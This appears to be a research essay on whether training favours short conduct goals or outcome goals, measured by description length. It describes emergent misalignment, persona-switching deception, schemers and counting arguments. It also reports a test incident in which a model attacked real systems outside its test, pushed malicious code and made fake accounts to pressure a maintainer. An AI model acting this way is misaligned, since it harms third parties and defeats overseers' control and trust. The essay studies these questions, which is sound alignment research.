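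However, both documents rely heavily on what the reader already understands. Under the Model Spec, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentions swearing, so the model has to infer this from what it knows about pirates. The Model Spec also tells the model to use common sense to judge whether an earlier instruction still applies, taking into account the time between messages. Anthropic says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because Claude learned from human text. The character counts are therefore upper bounds on K(g | w), the length given a world model that already contains the concepts of honesty, harm and pirates. They don't show how long the same rules would be if written for a machine that knew nothing.

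The Model Spec also gives some evidence about which kind of goal needs the extra length. It opens with the company's aims for the world, such as preventing serious harm to users and others. OpenAI then calls its overarching goals "too broad to dictate specific actions" where they conflict. Most of the document consists of instructions, some of them very short. One ranks the sources of orders in five levels, from fixed rules down to guidelines. Another makes a later instruction override an earlier one at the same level, which settles most of what "do what the operator asks" left open about conflicting orders. When two of the fixed rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, so the answer to a dilemma like the one during the strike takes only a few bits.

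The firmest rules are mostly act rules. They require the model to avoid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, rather than to make catastrophes as rare as possible by whatever means work. But rules about acts aren't fully separate from concern for outcomes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition describes minimising harm as both respecting firm boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

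The new edition relies more on the reader. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company reorganised the document around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care), and Newsroom America reports that it retired much of the detailed style guidance. One would expect this if better world models let a short reference replace a page of rules. The names of the five values would take perhaps 130 bits, but they don't settle what to do when two values conflict. A strict order of priority would take only 7 more bits, since five values have 120 possible orders. The remaining pages suggest that OpenAI doesn't think a strict order would be enough.

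Even a whole rule book can be specified briefly if the model already knows it. Willison recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values that wasn't in its instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. For a model that has learned the text this well, the goal "follow the constitution" takes only about 30 bits, enough to specify the concepts of following and of that document. The document's 150,000 bits now count towards the world model instead of the goal. Training on a detailed description of an outcome goal would shorten that goal in the same way, so a developer can partly choose which goals are short by choosing what the model reads before its goals form.

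## Measuring personas and instruction-following in trained language models

A model that has memorized Anthropic's constitution needs only about 30 bits to specify "follow the constitution". Pretraining similarly reduces the bits needed to specify a character. To predict the next line of a novel, an interview or a forum argument, a language model has to predict what each speaker would say, so it learns how people of many kinds talk and behave. This knowledge counts as part of the world model, so a persona goal only has to pick out one character.

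By the frequency-based count, "act as a conscientious, experienced warehouse manager would" takes 74 bits for its concepts and 20 for the logic joining them. The total of 94 is close to the 92 bits for the instruction-following goal and well above the 51 for the parcel goal. But a character needn't be specified through concepts. If the model can imitate a different character for each of the eight billion people alive, a number can identify any one of them in 33 bits, or in fewer for the characters that come up most often.

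Outcome goals can be short for the same reason. The machine that turns everything into paperclips is a familiar character in writing about AI, and human writing also has plenty of bosses who care only about results. Picking out either character should take about as many bits as picking out the conscientious manager. So even if training selects characters, that alone doesn't favour conduct goals.

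### Anthropic's account of persona selection

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and that character's traits largely explain how the finished model behaves. They don't present the idea as new, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

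Marks and colleagues argue partly from simplicity. They expect post-training to adapt machinery the model already has, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones in different vertebrates, rather than build a separate source of goal-directed behaviour. Pretraining gives the model general machinery for imitating agents who pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations, and a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have given the replies that developers reward.

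This reverses the usual simplicity argument. If training favours short additions to what a model already contains, and the model contains thousands of characters, then training should favour a character over a new goal with its own planner. The argument depends on pretraining. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters to reuse.

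It also depends on post-training adding little that is new, and the evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which under 1% of a model's features (patterns of activity that researchers can match to concepts) were specific to the post-trained version, and a study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. But they also cite a study in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect that much larger amounts of post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character.

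### Narrow training that changes the whole character

The best-known evidence for the account is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a language model on simple coding tasks in which a user supplied an unfinished program and the reply completed it with code containing a security hole that nobody had asked for. In one example, an app for medical patients passes user data to a Python function whose documentation warns never to use it on untrusted data. After this training, the model sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

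Other kinds of narrow training have similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of its answers counted as misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2.

On the persona account, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply. Someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on insecure code also makes the Assistant more malicious. "Be a worse character" fits the training data about as well as "Write insecure code when completing programs, and otherwise behave as before", and it is shorter because it doesn't have to specify when the bad behaviour applies.

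Two variations support this reading. In the first, known as inoculation prompting, developers keep the insecure code but change the user's request to ask for it explicitly. The model then doesn't become broadly misaligned, because a helpful person would also write insecure code on request. The replies are the same in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

In the second variation, the training data is harmless. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. A few old names were enough to evoke a person from that period. Training on plain statements can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When researchers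 told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training had included no examples of doing so.

If the warehouse company rewards its system for giving customers optimistic delivery dates, the system may therefore become more like a manager who tells people what they want to hear. Such a manager would also play down a damaged rack in a report to the operator.

### Could the account have predicted the opposite?

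In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, a critic argued that most of the evidence would have seemed to support the account whatever the results. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, and very few are saboteurs. So if models trained on insecure code had stayed pleasant, supporters could have said the training had selected a well-meaning but sloppy programmer.

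An example with invented figures shows how much the result depends on how often each kind of programmer writes insecure code. Suppose that before the training, the model gives a 98.9% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 1% to a sloppy one and 0.1% to a saboteur. A careful programmer writes insecure code in one reply in a thousand, a sloppy one in one in five, and a saboteur in four in five. One insecure reply then raises the probability of a saboteur to 21%, two raise it to 61%, and six raise it to 99.8%. But saboteurs may write mostly good code to avoid being caught. If they write insecure code in one reply in five and sloppy programmers do so in four in five, then after six insecure replies the sloppy programmer is about 41,000 times as likely as the saboteur.

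One of the post's authors replied that the training data doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. By his estimate, about a sixth of the examples add, for no reason, a command that gives every user full access to a file. He also pointed out that broadly malicious behaviour is still quite rare in these models, and that the claim is only that it becomes more common. This is a fair defence of the direction of the effect. But the rarity also shows that fine-tuning doesn't update the model's picture of the Assistant as sharply as the calculation above predicts, since thousands of such examples should have left almost no doubt about the character. The critic accepted that the bird names are harder to explain away, and asked researchers to make predictions before seeing the results.

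Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some direct evidence about whether the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. They varied the learning schedule in one such experiment, looking for a solution that fitted the narrow data and left the rest of the model's behaviour alone. They found no strong run that fitted the data as well and scored better on general alignment. They also found that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So how the misalignment spreads seems to depend partly on what the model had already learned.

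A search that finds no narrow solution doesn't prove that every narrow solution is longer, because a short solution can be hard for training to reach. One commenter on *The persona selection model* distinguishes how common or simple a character is in the model from how close it is to the character the model already plays, though people tend to call both "simple". Training might settle on a broadly bad character because it is close to the current one, even if a more distant character would take fewer bits to describe.

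### Directions for character traits

Researchers can also look for personas in a network's activations. A direction is a list of numbers that researchers can add to these activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions that control character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, the traits include evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and the direction for evil breaks down into more specific ones, such as those for insults and psychological manipulation. They also cite work on GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, which controls emergent misalignment and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters.

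Given the model, we may be able to specify a trait's direction with little more than a sentence or two describing the trait. A short program can compute the direction by running the model on some text that shows the trait and some that doesn't, then subtracting one set of average activations from the other. Writing out the direction's 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each would take 65,536 bits, about 700 times as many as the persona goal.

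*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining, before developers start to shape the Assistant, and that directions taken from early versions of a model still steer the finished one. It concludes that later training mostly strengthens or weakens a trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that narrow training also leaves at least one such direction in place. Applying an honesty direction from the original Llama model to the misaligned version raised that version's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. The original model had scored 56.3%. The same change reduced the misaligned share of answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so honesty accounted for only part of the change in character.

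The Assistant also seems to correspond to one of these directions. Marks and colleagues describe an "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same axis exists in models that have only been pretrained. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can push a model away from the Assistant end, so a model may drift from a persona even if that persona is easy to select. *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* reports that limiting this drift cut harmful responses from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B, without lowering its scores on tests of mathematics or instruction-following.

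This evidence may make the persona account look somewhat stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find mostly reused features even in a network that had also learned many new ones.

### What the character would do where no text describes it

A pointer to a character takes few bits because the model fills in the rest. It can do this well for most of what happens in a warehouse, because people have written a lot about late lorries, angry customers and tired staff. But they have written nothing reliable about a manager who reads every message in the company at once, runs as a thousand copies, and can foresee how each wording of a report would change the operator's next order. The conscientious manager's behaviour in that position depends on how the network extrapolates. Two models could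 behave the same way in every case that human writing covers and still behave differently in this one. If the company needs one particular extrapolation, specifying it takes more bits than the 94-bit phrase contains.

*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* applies this point to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its author grants that pretraining makes human characters easy to select, and compares selection to moving money between gamblers who are already rich. But the training data contains no superintelligent characters, so further training has to build the superintelligent part. The author sees no reason why the result should have the values a good person would reach by growing wiser in a way they would endorse.

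Some commenters objected by citing fiction, such as the benevolent machines in Iain Banks's Culture novels. The author answered that text about a fictional superintelligence is written by humans, so it can't show how a real one would think. Another commenter expected a model's motivations to carry over as it becomes more capable, since nothing forces it to work out, at some threshold, how a superintelligence would behave. This seems plausible for traits that training keeps reinforcing, but less plausible for cases that training never covered. Another reply was that people who enhanced their own intelligence would face the same problem. The problem also applies to outcome goals such as the parcel goal.

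The corrigible goal requires some of this missing behaviour. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being switched off or modified among the traits that rarely appear in fiction. A persona drawn from human writing would probably lack it, since a conscientious human manager doesn't readily accept being rewritten. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AI systems that behave well to the training data, which would move the description length of such traits into the world model. They also note that developers have to be careful about how they give a character a trait, because training a model to deny having something it would be expected to have could select for a character who lies.

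The Assistant is also an underspecified character. *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that most AI companies describe how the Assistant should behave (cheerfully, helpfully, and without embarrassing the company) and leave the model to infer what kind of person behaves that way. Several kinds would fit, including someone who sincerely wants to help and someone hiding resentment behind a professional manner.

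### Goals that belong to no character

A short persona might not be the only thing in the system that steers its behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network only simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant when that is useful. In between, there might be a simple mechanism that selects which character the network plays at each moment.

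They give an example of how such a mechanism could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully deny knowing about them. The warehouse system could likewise answer most questions as a manager who has seen the accident log, but answer the safety inspector as a clerk who hasn't.

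A mechanism that picks whichever persona will keep customers talking, or get the most parcels out, would in effect have an outcome goal, even if none of the personas shared it. The mechanism's description would be as long as that goal's, plus a little code for switching personas. Measuring how few bits it takes to select a persona wouldn't reveal the mechanism. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be unsophisticated and its goal to be predictable from the training. But one commenter saw no reason why more post-training couldn't make it more sophisticated.

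Heavy reinforcement learning could also change the character itself. In the same discussion, a commenter quoted the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast in which a model starts with the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Training on long tasks then gradually changes what "honest" means, until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. The pointer stays just as short, but it now refers to a different concept. Marks and colleagues said that the persona account hadn't seemed to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers did much more post-training. They said it might start to fail on unfamiliar work such as running physical infrastructure across hundreds of factories, and a large enough warehouse business would come close to that.

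### The shortest program that follows instructions

Researchers have measured instruction-following more directly than personas. Early studies tested how little it takes to make a pretrained model follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that 1,000 training examples were enough. In 2024, Lin and colleagues did it without changing the weights, using a carefully designed prompt. Both results suggested that pretrained models already had the ability, but a number of examples is hard to compare with the length of a prompt.

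Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put such results on one scale. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can read θ for free.

This is conditional description length again, with a test score in place of a goal. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs and measured their lengths. A program could contain a prompt, training examples, or changes to the weights, all in compressed form. They wrote the programs in Python and counted the standard libraries as part of the language.

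The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, the largest model reached 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the translation score of a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts did best among very short programs, and training examples did best among medium-length ones. Changes to the weights reached the highest scores but required the longest programs.

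The test of instruction-following was IFEval, which consists of instructions that a computer can check, such as a minimum number of words. Getting the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best score on IFEval took about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, compared with about 5 million bits for its best score in mathematics. This difference does not by itself show that following instructions is five times as complex as solving mathematics problems, or that conduct is more complex than outcomes.

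The order reverses, however, in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Its mathematics scores levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, while IFEval took little more than 10 million, so the mathematics programs were thousands of times longer. All these figures are upper bounds and depend on the target score. The last few percentage points can take far more bits than all the earlier ones. For example, half a kilobyte was enough for the jump to 72.2%.

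Post-training made the programs needed for both tests much shorter. Afterwards, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3. This may be partly because their post-training included training data for both tests. But the result fits the idea that a developer can choose which behaviours have short programs by choosing what the model learns beforehand.

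### Reasoning from 13 numbers

Some of the smallest measured updates come from mathematics. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest parameters they could adjust to make a model reason better.

A network stores most of its weights in large tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries, and ordinary training can adjust all of them. A common shortcut is to add a rank-1 update, the product of one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Across a model with 8 billion parameters, that still comes to about 3 million. Morris and colleagues trained far fewer. They built each update from the main patterns already in the table, combined them using fixed random matrices, and trained only a short list of numbers that set how much of each random matrix to use. Many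 tables could share the same list.

With 13 such numbers, which take up 208 bits at 16 bits each, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%, and with only one, it gained about 4 percentage points. On six harder sets of problems, 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from full training.

These scores came from reinforcement learning that checked only whether the final answer was right. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model to copy worked solutions instead, it scored 83% when they trained 13 numbers and only 84% when they trained 120. They suggest that worked solutions contain a lot of irrelevant detail, such as wording, and the model can't tell which parts to learn. A reward carries much less information. Their reinforcement learning used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the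 set, so the right-or-wrong marks carried at most 90,000 bits. The size of an update therefore reflects how developers trained the model as well as what it learned.

Other papers also report that outcome-scored training needs few trainable parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method to compress what a model learned into as little as one number, to prove limits on how badly the model can do on new problems. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, updates of the lowest ranks perform about as well as full training.

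Comparing the 1,000 examples or single prompt that produce instruction-following with the 208 bits for mathematics isn't a fair way to judge whether conduct goals or outcome goals are shorter. Morris and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so their 208 bits leave out whatever that took, while Zhou's and Lin's results start from models with only pretraining. The review offers a slightly better comparison because it also covers training on human feedback, where people's judgements of the replies set the reward. There too, low-rank updates to a model of 7 billion parameters matched full training or slightly beat it. Small updates seem to be enough for both kinds of training, so an update's small size doesn't show which kind of goal is simpler.

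It isn't clear that the mathematics results concern an outcome goal. The developers scored outcomes, but each problem was also a request, so a model that solves it may just be doing what the user asked. Conversely, IFEval is supposed to measure obedience, but a program checks the result, so a system whose only goal was to pass checks would do equally well.

### Why a test score isn't a goal

The logic of the measure shows what these numbers can say about goals. Suppose a goal g would lead a model to score at least δ on a test. A program that specifies g and tells the model to pursue it is then one of the programs that pass, so the shortest one can't be longer:

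C(T_δ | θ) ≤ K(g | θ) + c,

where c is the length of the code that puts the goal to use. If we knew C exactly, it would give us a minimum length for every goal that passes the test. But researchers have only upper bounds on C. Knowing that C is at most 25 million bits doesn't tell us that a goal of following instructions needs even 50 bits, and it doesn't tell us that such a goal fits within 25 million.

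The shortest program for a test may also contain no goal. It might get a model to pass IFEval just by bringing out a habit of counting words and checking formats. In the warehouse, a program that gets the system through a month of ordinary requests might not determine what the system does when the operator halts deliveries.

A better test would include such halts, though a schemer could still pass it. With halts included, the program would have to reproduce the right conduct in more kinds of situations. It might have to be much longer, or hardly longer at all if the model's concept of following instructions already covers the new cases.

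### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

A model can have the right concept and apply it correctly when asked, but still not act on it. An unusually clear example occurred in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could break into computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left the model's internet access on and switched off the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

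*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting into a system by tampering with software the system relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. In some runs they let the model act, and in others they asked it what the test allowed. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5, but they found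 similar results in models from other companies.

A norm such as "don't attack anyone outside the test" looks very short for a model like this. Its answers show that it has the concepts and can apply them to the case in front of it, so by the earlier method the norm would take perhaps a hundred bits. That estimate leaves out whatever is needed to make the model act on the norm. Carlsmith's distinction between grasping a concept and being motivated by it is usually applied to hypothetical systems, but this experiment shows a real model grasping a concept without being motivated by it.

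The gap may arise because the model's goal doesn't include the norm, or because it includes the norm but gives the task more weight. The model may also avoid harming people it believes are real, while its pursuit of the task distorts its judgement of who is real. The warehouse norm could fail in the same way. It forbids dates that the system expects to miss, so a system under pressure to please customers could technically comply by becoming too optimistic about the lorries. Preventing this requires either an extra clause about how the system forms its expectations or a planner that doesn't let its aims affect its beliefs, and the 102 bits for the norm include neither.

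The attacks could have come from an outcome goal, such as "get the data by any means", or from a crude instruction-following goal that takes the task literally and ignores the limits a reasonable person would read into it. The model's invalid justifications fit either goal, and they make its reasoning a poor guide to which one it had. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that these justifications could also make such models harder to monitor.

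An experiment with pretraining suggests that representing a norm and acting on it are separate steps in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests whether developers can build values into a persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the resulting model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, and the paper concludes that post-training is still needed to turn the values into behaviour.

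To compare the length of norms with the length of outcome goals, one would want to find the smallest change that makes a model stop attacking in the recreated test while leaving its skills intact. Mythos 5 often recognises the harm when asked, even without any change.

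## From a difference in length to a prediction about training

Even if we knew exactly how many bits each goal adds to a trained model, we would still need to know how strongly that difference affects which goal training produces. Carlsmith allows 50 extra parameters for a well-behaved goal, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. A difference this small could still matter a lot. If training picks each solution with a probability proportional to 2^(−length), a gap of 50 bits makes the shorter goal 2^50, or about 10^15, times as likely.

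The arithmetic is right in both cases. The two readings differ in what they assume about training.

On Carlsmith's reading, a short goal helps because it leaves more parameters for other work that earns reward. Suppose doubling the size of a trillion-parameter model would raise its score by 10 points. At that rate, an extra 50 parameters would raise the score by less than a billionth of a point, which is far too little to influence training.

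The other reading treats training as a random draw from all the settings of the weights that fit the data. Suppose the weights hold N bits, one goal fixes 100 of them, another fixes 150, and the rest can take any value. Then 2^(N − 100) settings contain the first goal and 2^(N − 150) contain the second, so the first is 2^50 times as likely. N cancels out, so the gap matters just as much in a bigger model.

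The second reading has some experimental support. Besides the work on small networks that links low complexity to high probability, Hubinger cites research comparing how often ordinary training finds a particular solution with how often random sampling would find it. The two probabilities were fairly similar. But these results are weak evidence about what happens when a company starts from one pretrained language model and adjusts it for a while, and they don't show that each bit in a pointer fixes exactly one bit of the weights.

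The earlier estimates for the warehouse show how far apart the readings are:

| Gap between the parcel and instruction-following goals | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds if each bit halves the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits (at most, with one pointer each) | 1 in 170 billion | 64 to 1 |
| 24 bits (concepts priced by frequency) | 1 in 42 billion | 17 million to 1 |
| 43 bits (both goals written out in full) | 1 in 23 billion | 9 trillion to 1 |

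The second reading requires very accurate lengths, because an error of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of a million. The estimates for the warehouse are far less accurate than that. The odds could drop from trillions to one down to 64 to 1 depending only on whether the model has a single concept for doing what someone asks.

### When the data decide

Length competes with fit to the training data, as it did in the digit experiment. If goal A is ΔL bits shorter than goal B, but B saves ΔD bits per example by predicting the rewarded behaviour better, then after N examples

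odds of A against B = 2^(ΔL − N × ΔD).

With a gap of 43 bits and a million examples, B wins if it saves more than 0.000043 bits per example.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a commenter points out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix the agent that ran to the coin's usual location. Many strange goals would also have matched those episodes, but the agent learned to go for the coin. Halting deliveries on a few shifts could likewise be enough to fix the warehouse system.

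More data of the same kind can't help when both solutions give the same answers. Hubinger describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When researchers swap the colours, the network classifies by colour, although shape would have fitted the training data just as well. He takes this to show that the network's biases determine which of the equally well-fitting solutions it learns. A commenter thought the way developers prepare images matters more, because networks often learn from small random crops that show an object's texture but rarely its whole shape, and they learn to use shape when the crops are larger. Hubinger replied that the data and the biases are both essential. If the commenter is right about the crops, developers can influence which solution is easier to learn without adding examples that distinguish the two.

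A schemer is the hardest case, because it tries to give the right answers whatever the developers add. But it may still do slightly worse than an obedient system, because its extra reasoning uses computation that the obedient system can devote to the task. If this put the schemer 0.0001 bits behind on each example, it would be 100 bits behind after a million examples, more than twice the 43-bit gap.

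Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed counts against schemers but doubts that it will be enough to prevent them. In one set of translation experiments, the networks that were just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new text. Developers therefore have good reason to build larger networks, which have spare computation.

### One short goal or a large class

Predicting what kind of system training will produce requires the total probability of all the goals that kind of system could have. If each goal has a weight of 2^(−length), the weight of a class of goals is the sum of its members' weights.

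Suppose the only conduct goal that fits the training takes 60 bits to specify. Suppose also that it takes 20 bits to specify that a system wants something far-reaching, and another 60 to specify what it wants. Each far-reaching goal then takes 80 bits, so it is about a million times less likely than the conduct goal. But there are 2^60 such goals, and their combined weight is 2^60 × 2^(−80) = 2^(−20), about a trillion times the weight of the conduct goal.

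One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post concludes that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next can supply the goal. This reasoning works for schemers, because almost any far-reaching goal gives them a reason to score well, but not for a system that pursues its goal openly, because most randomly chosen goals would make it fail its training. The large number of possible goals is therefore a reason to expect schemers, but not to expect outcome goals in general.

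Conduct goals form a class too. The instruction-following goal has 65,536 complete versions of 108 bits each. If one version in eight fits the training, those that fit have a combined weight of 2^(−95), which is 2^13 times the weight of any single version.

Hubinger estimates the weight of each class from its simplest member, which he thinks works well when simplicity drives training. This estimate would fail in the example above, where the class with the shortest member has far less total weight. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

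### The counting argument

The counting argument can also be made without measuring length. In what Belrose and Pope call Carlsmith's strict version, a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer could score well with a very wide range of goals. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

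Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, which concludes that we should expect networks to memorise their training examples because there are more ways to memorise than to generalise. A network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific, while one that memorises can do anything at all on new examples. Belrose and Pope do the count for a network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. The network learned to add, although the share of those functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute.

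This happens even though networks can represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found such solutions by rewarding networks for failing on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and close to chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% accuracy.

According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random line across a circle, from edge to edge. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how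 we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. A count of goals also depends on how we list them. If we list everything a system could want more of, we get mostly outcome goals, but if we list everyone it could obey, we get eight billion conduct goals.

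A commenter replied that goals compatible with human happiness make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable list of goals. The author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, but it isn't hard for a selection process to produce legs. This seems right, because the result depends on the selection process. The author still thinks counting goals should change our expectations a little, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow.

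Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, which he calls hazy. There seem to be many ways for a system to scheme and still score well, so without some reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. If we then learn that he played golf last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we still know little about where he eats. On this view, we similarly learn little about whether networks will scheme from the discovery that they don't memorise.

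Carlsmith keeps this argument separate from the one about simplicity. The distinction matters because simplicity may be why the parody fails. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post notes that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect a network to learn addition. We would then have to count schemers the same way, and nobody knows how to do that for a large model.

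Belrose and Pope also reject the simplicity argument. They expect the known biases of networks to make scheming less likely, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. They also doubt that networks store a goal separately, where its length could matter. In their example, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching harder would turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the theatre constantly and never operating, but it wouldn't make the system scheme against lawyers.

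They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. In 2022, Hubinger's off-the-cuff figure was about 90%, if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely. The two forecasts have different conditions, but their odds differ by a factor of about 9,000, or 13 bits. Using one rarer concept adds more than that to the warehouse count, so none of our length estimates could settle the disagreement.

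### Would the system want hydrogen?

The simplicity argument also predicts which outcome goal a schemer would have. Carlsmith points out that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't affect the result, we should expect the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal is "maximise hydrogen", a system should end up with it even after spending its whole training collecting gold coins.

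By the frequency-based count, "as much hydrogen as possible" takes 30 bits: 10 for "number", 16 for "hydrogen" and 4 to join them. The parcel phrase takes 51. If each bit halves the probability, a warehouse system that schemes for hydrogen is about two million times as likely as one that schemes for parcels. So if this assumption lets a small difference in length rule out conduct goals, it also rules out the outcome goal most people would worry about in a warehouse.

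Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and notes that most stories about schemers give them goals related to their training, such as gold for all time. Human goals are also connected to reproduction in ways we can understand, although the results of evolution may have depended heavily on the route it took.

One could reply that concepts prominent in training take fewer bits to express, just as "threat" seems simpler to us than "hydrogen", probably because threats mattered more to our ancestors. Conduct goals would then also become simpler relative to goals about hydrogen, but not necessarily relative to goals about parcels. If "parcel", "delivered" and "operator" all fell from 16 bits to 10, the parcel goal, which uses two of these concepts, would shrink by 12 bits, and the instruction-following goal, which uses one, would shrink by only 6.

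Some people expect goals to keep getting simpler as systems become more capable. They argue that more intelligent systems compress what they store, including their goals. Some philosophers have come to value only total pleasure, which suggests that reflection can reduce a complicated set of human wants to one simple aim.

There are two good replies. First, a capable system has plenty of storage, so it has no reason to simplify a goal if the simpler version serves it worse. Second, compressing knowledge is different from simplifying goals. A network needs an enormous amount of machinery to reduce a photograph to the single idea "dog", but then any goal can use that idea with little added length. If the world model reduces both "delivered" and "what the operator means" to single entries, better compression brings the two goals closer in length.

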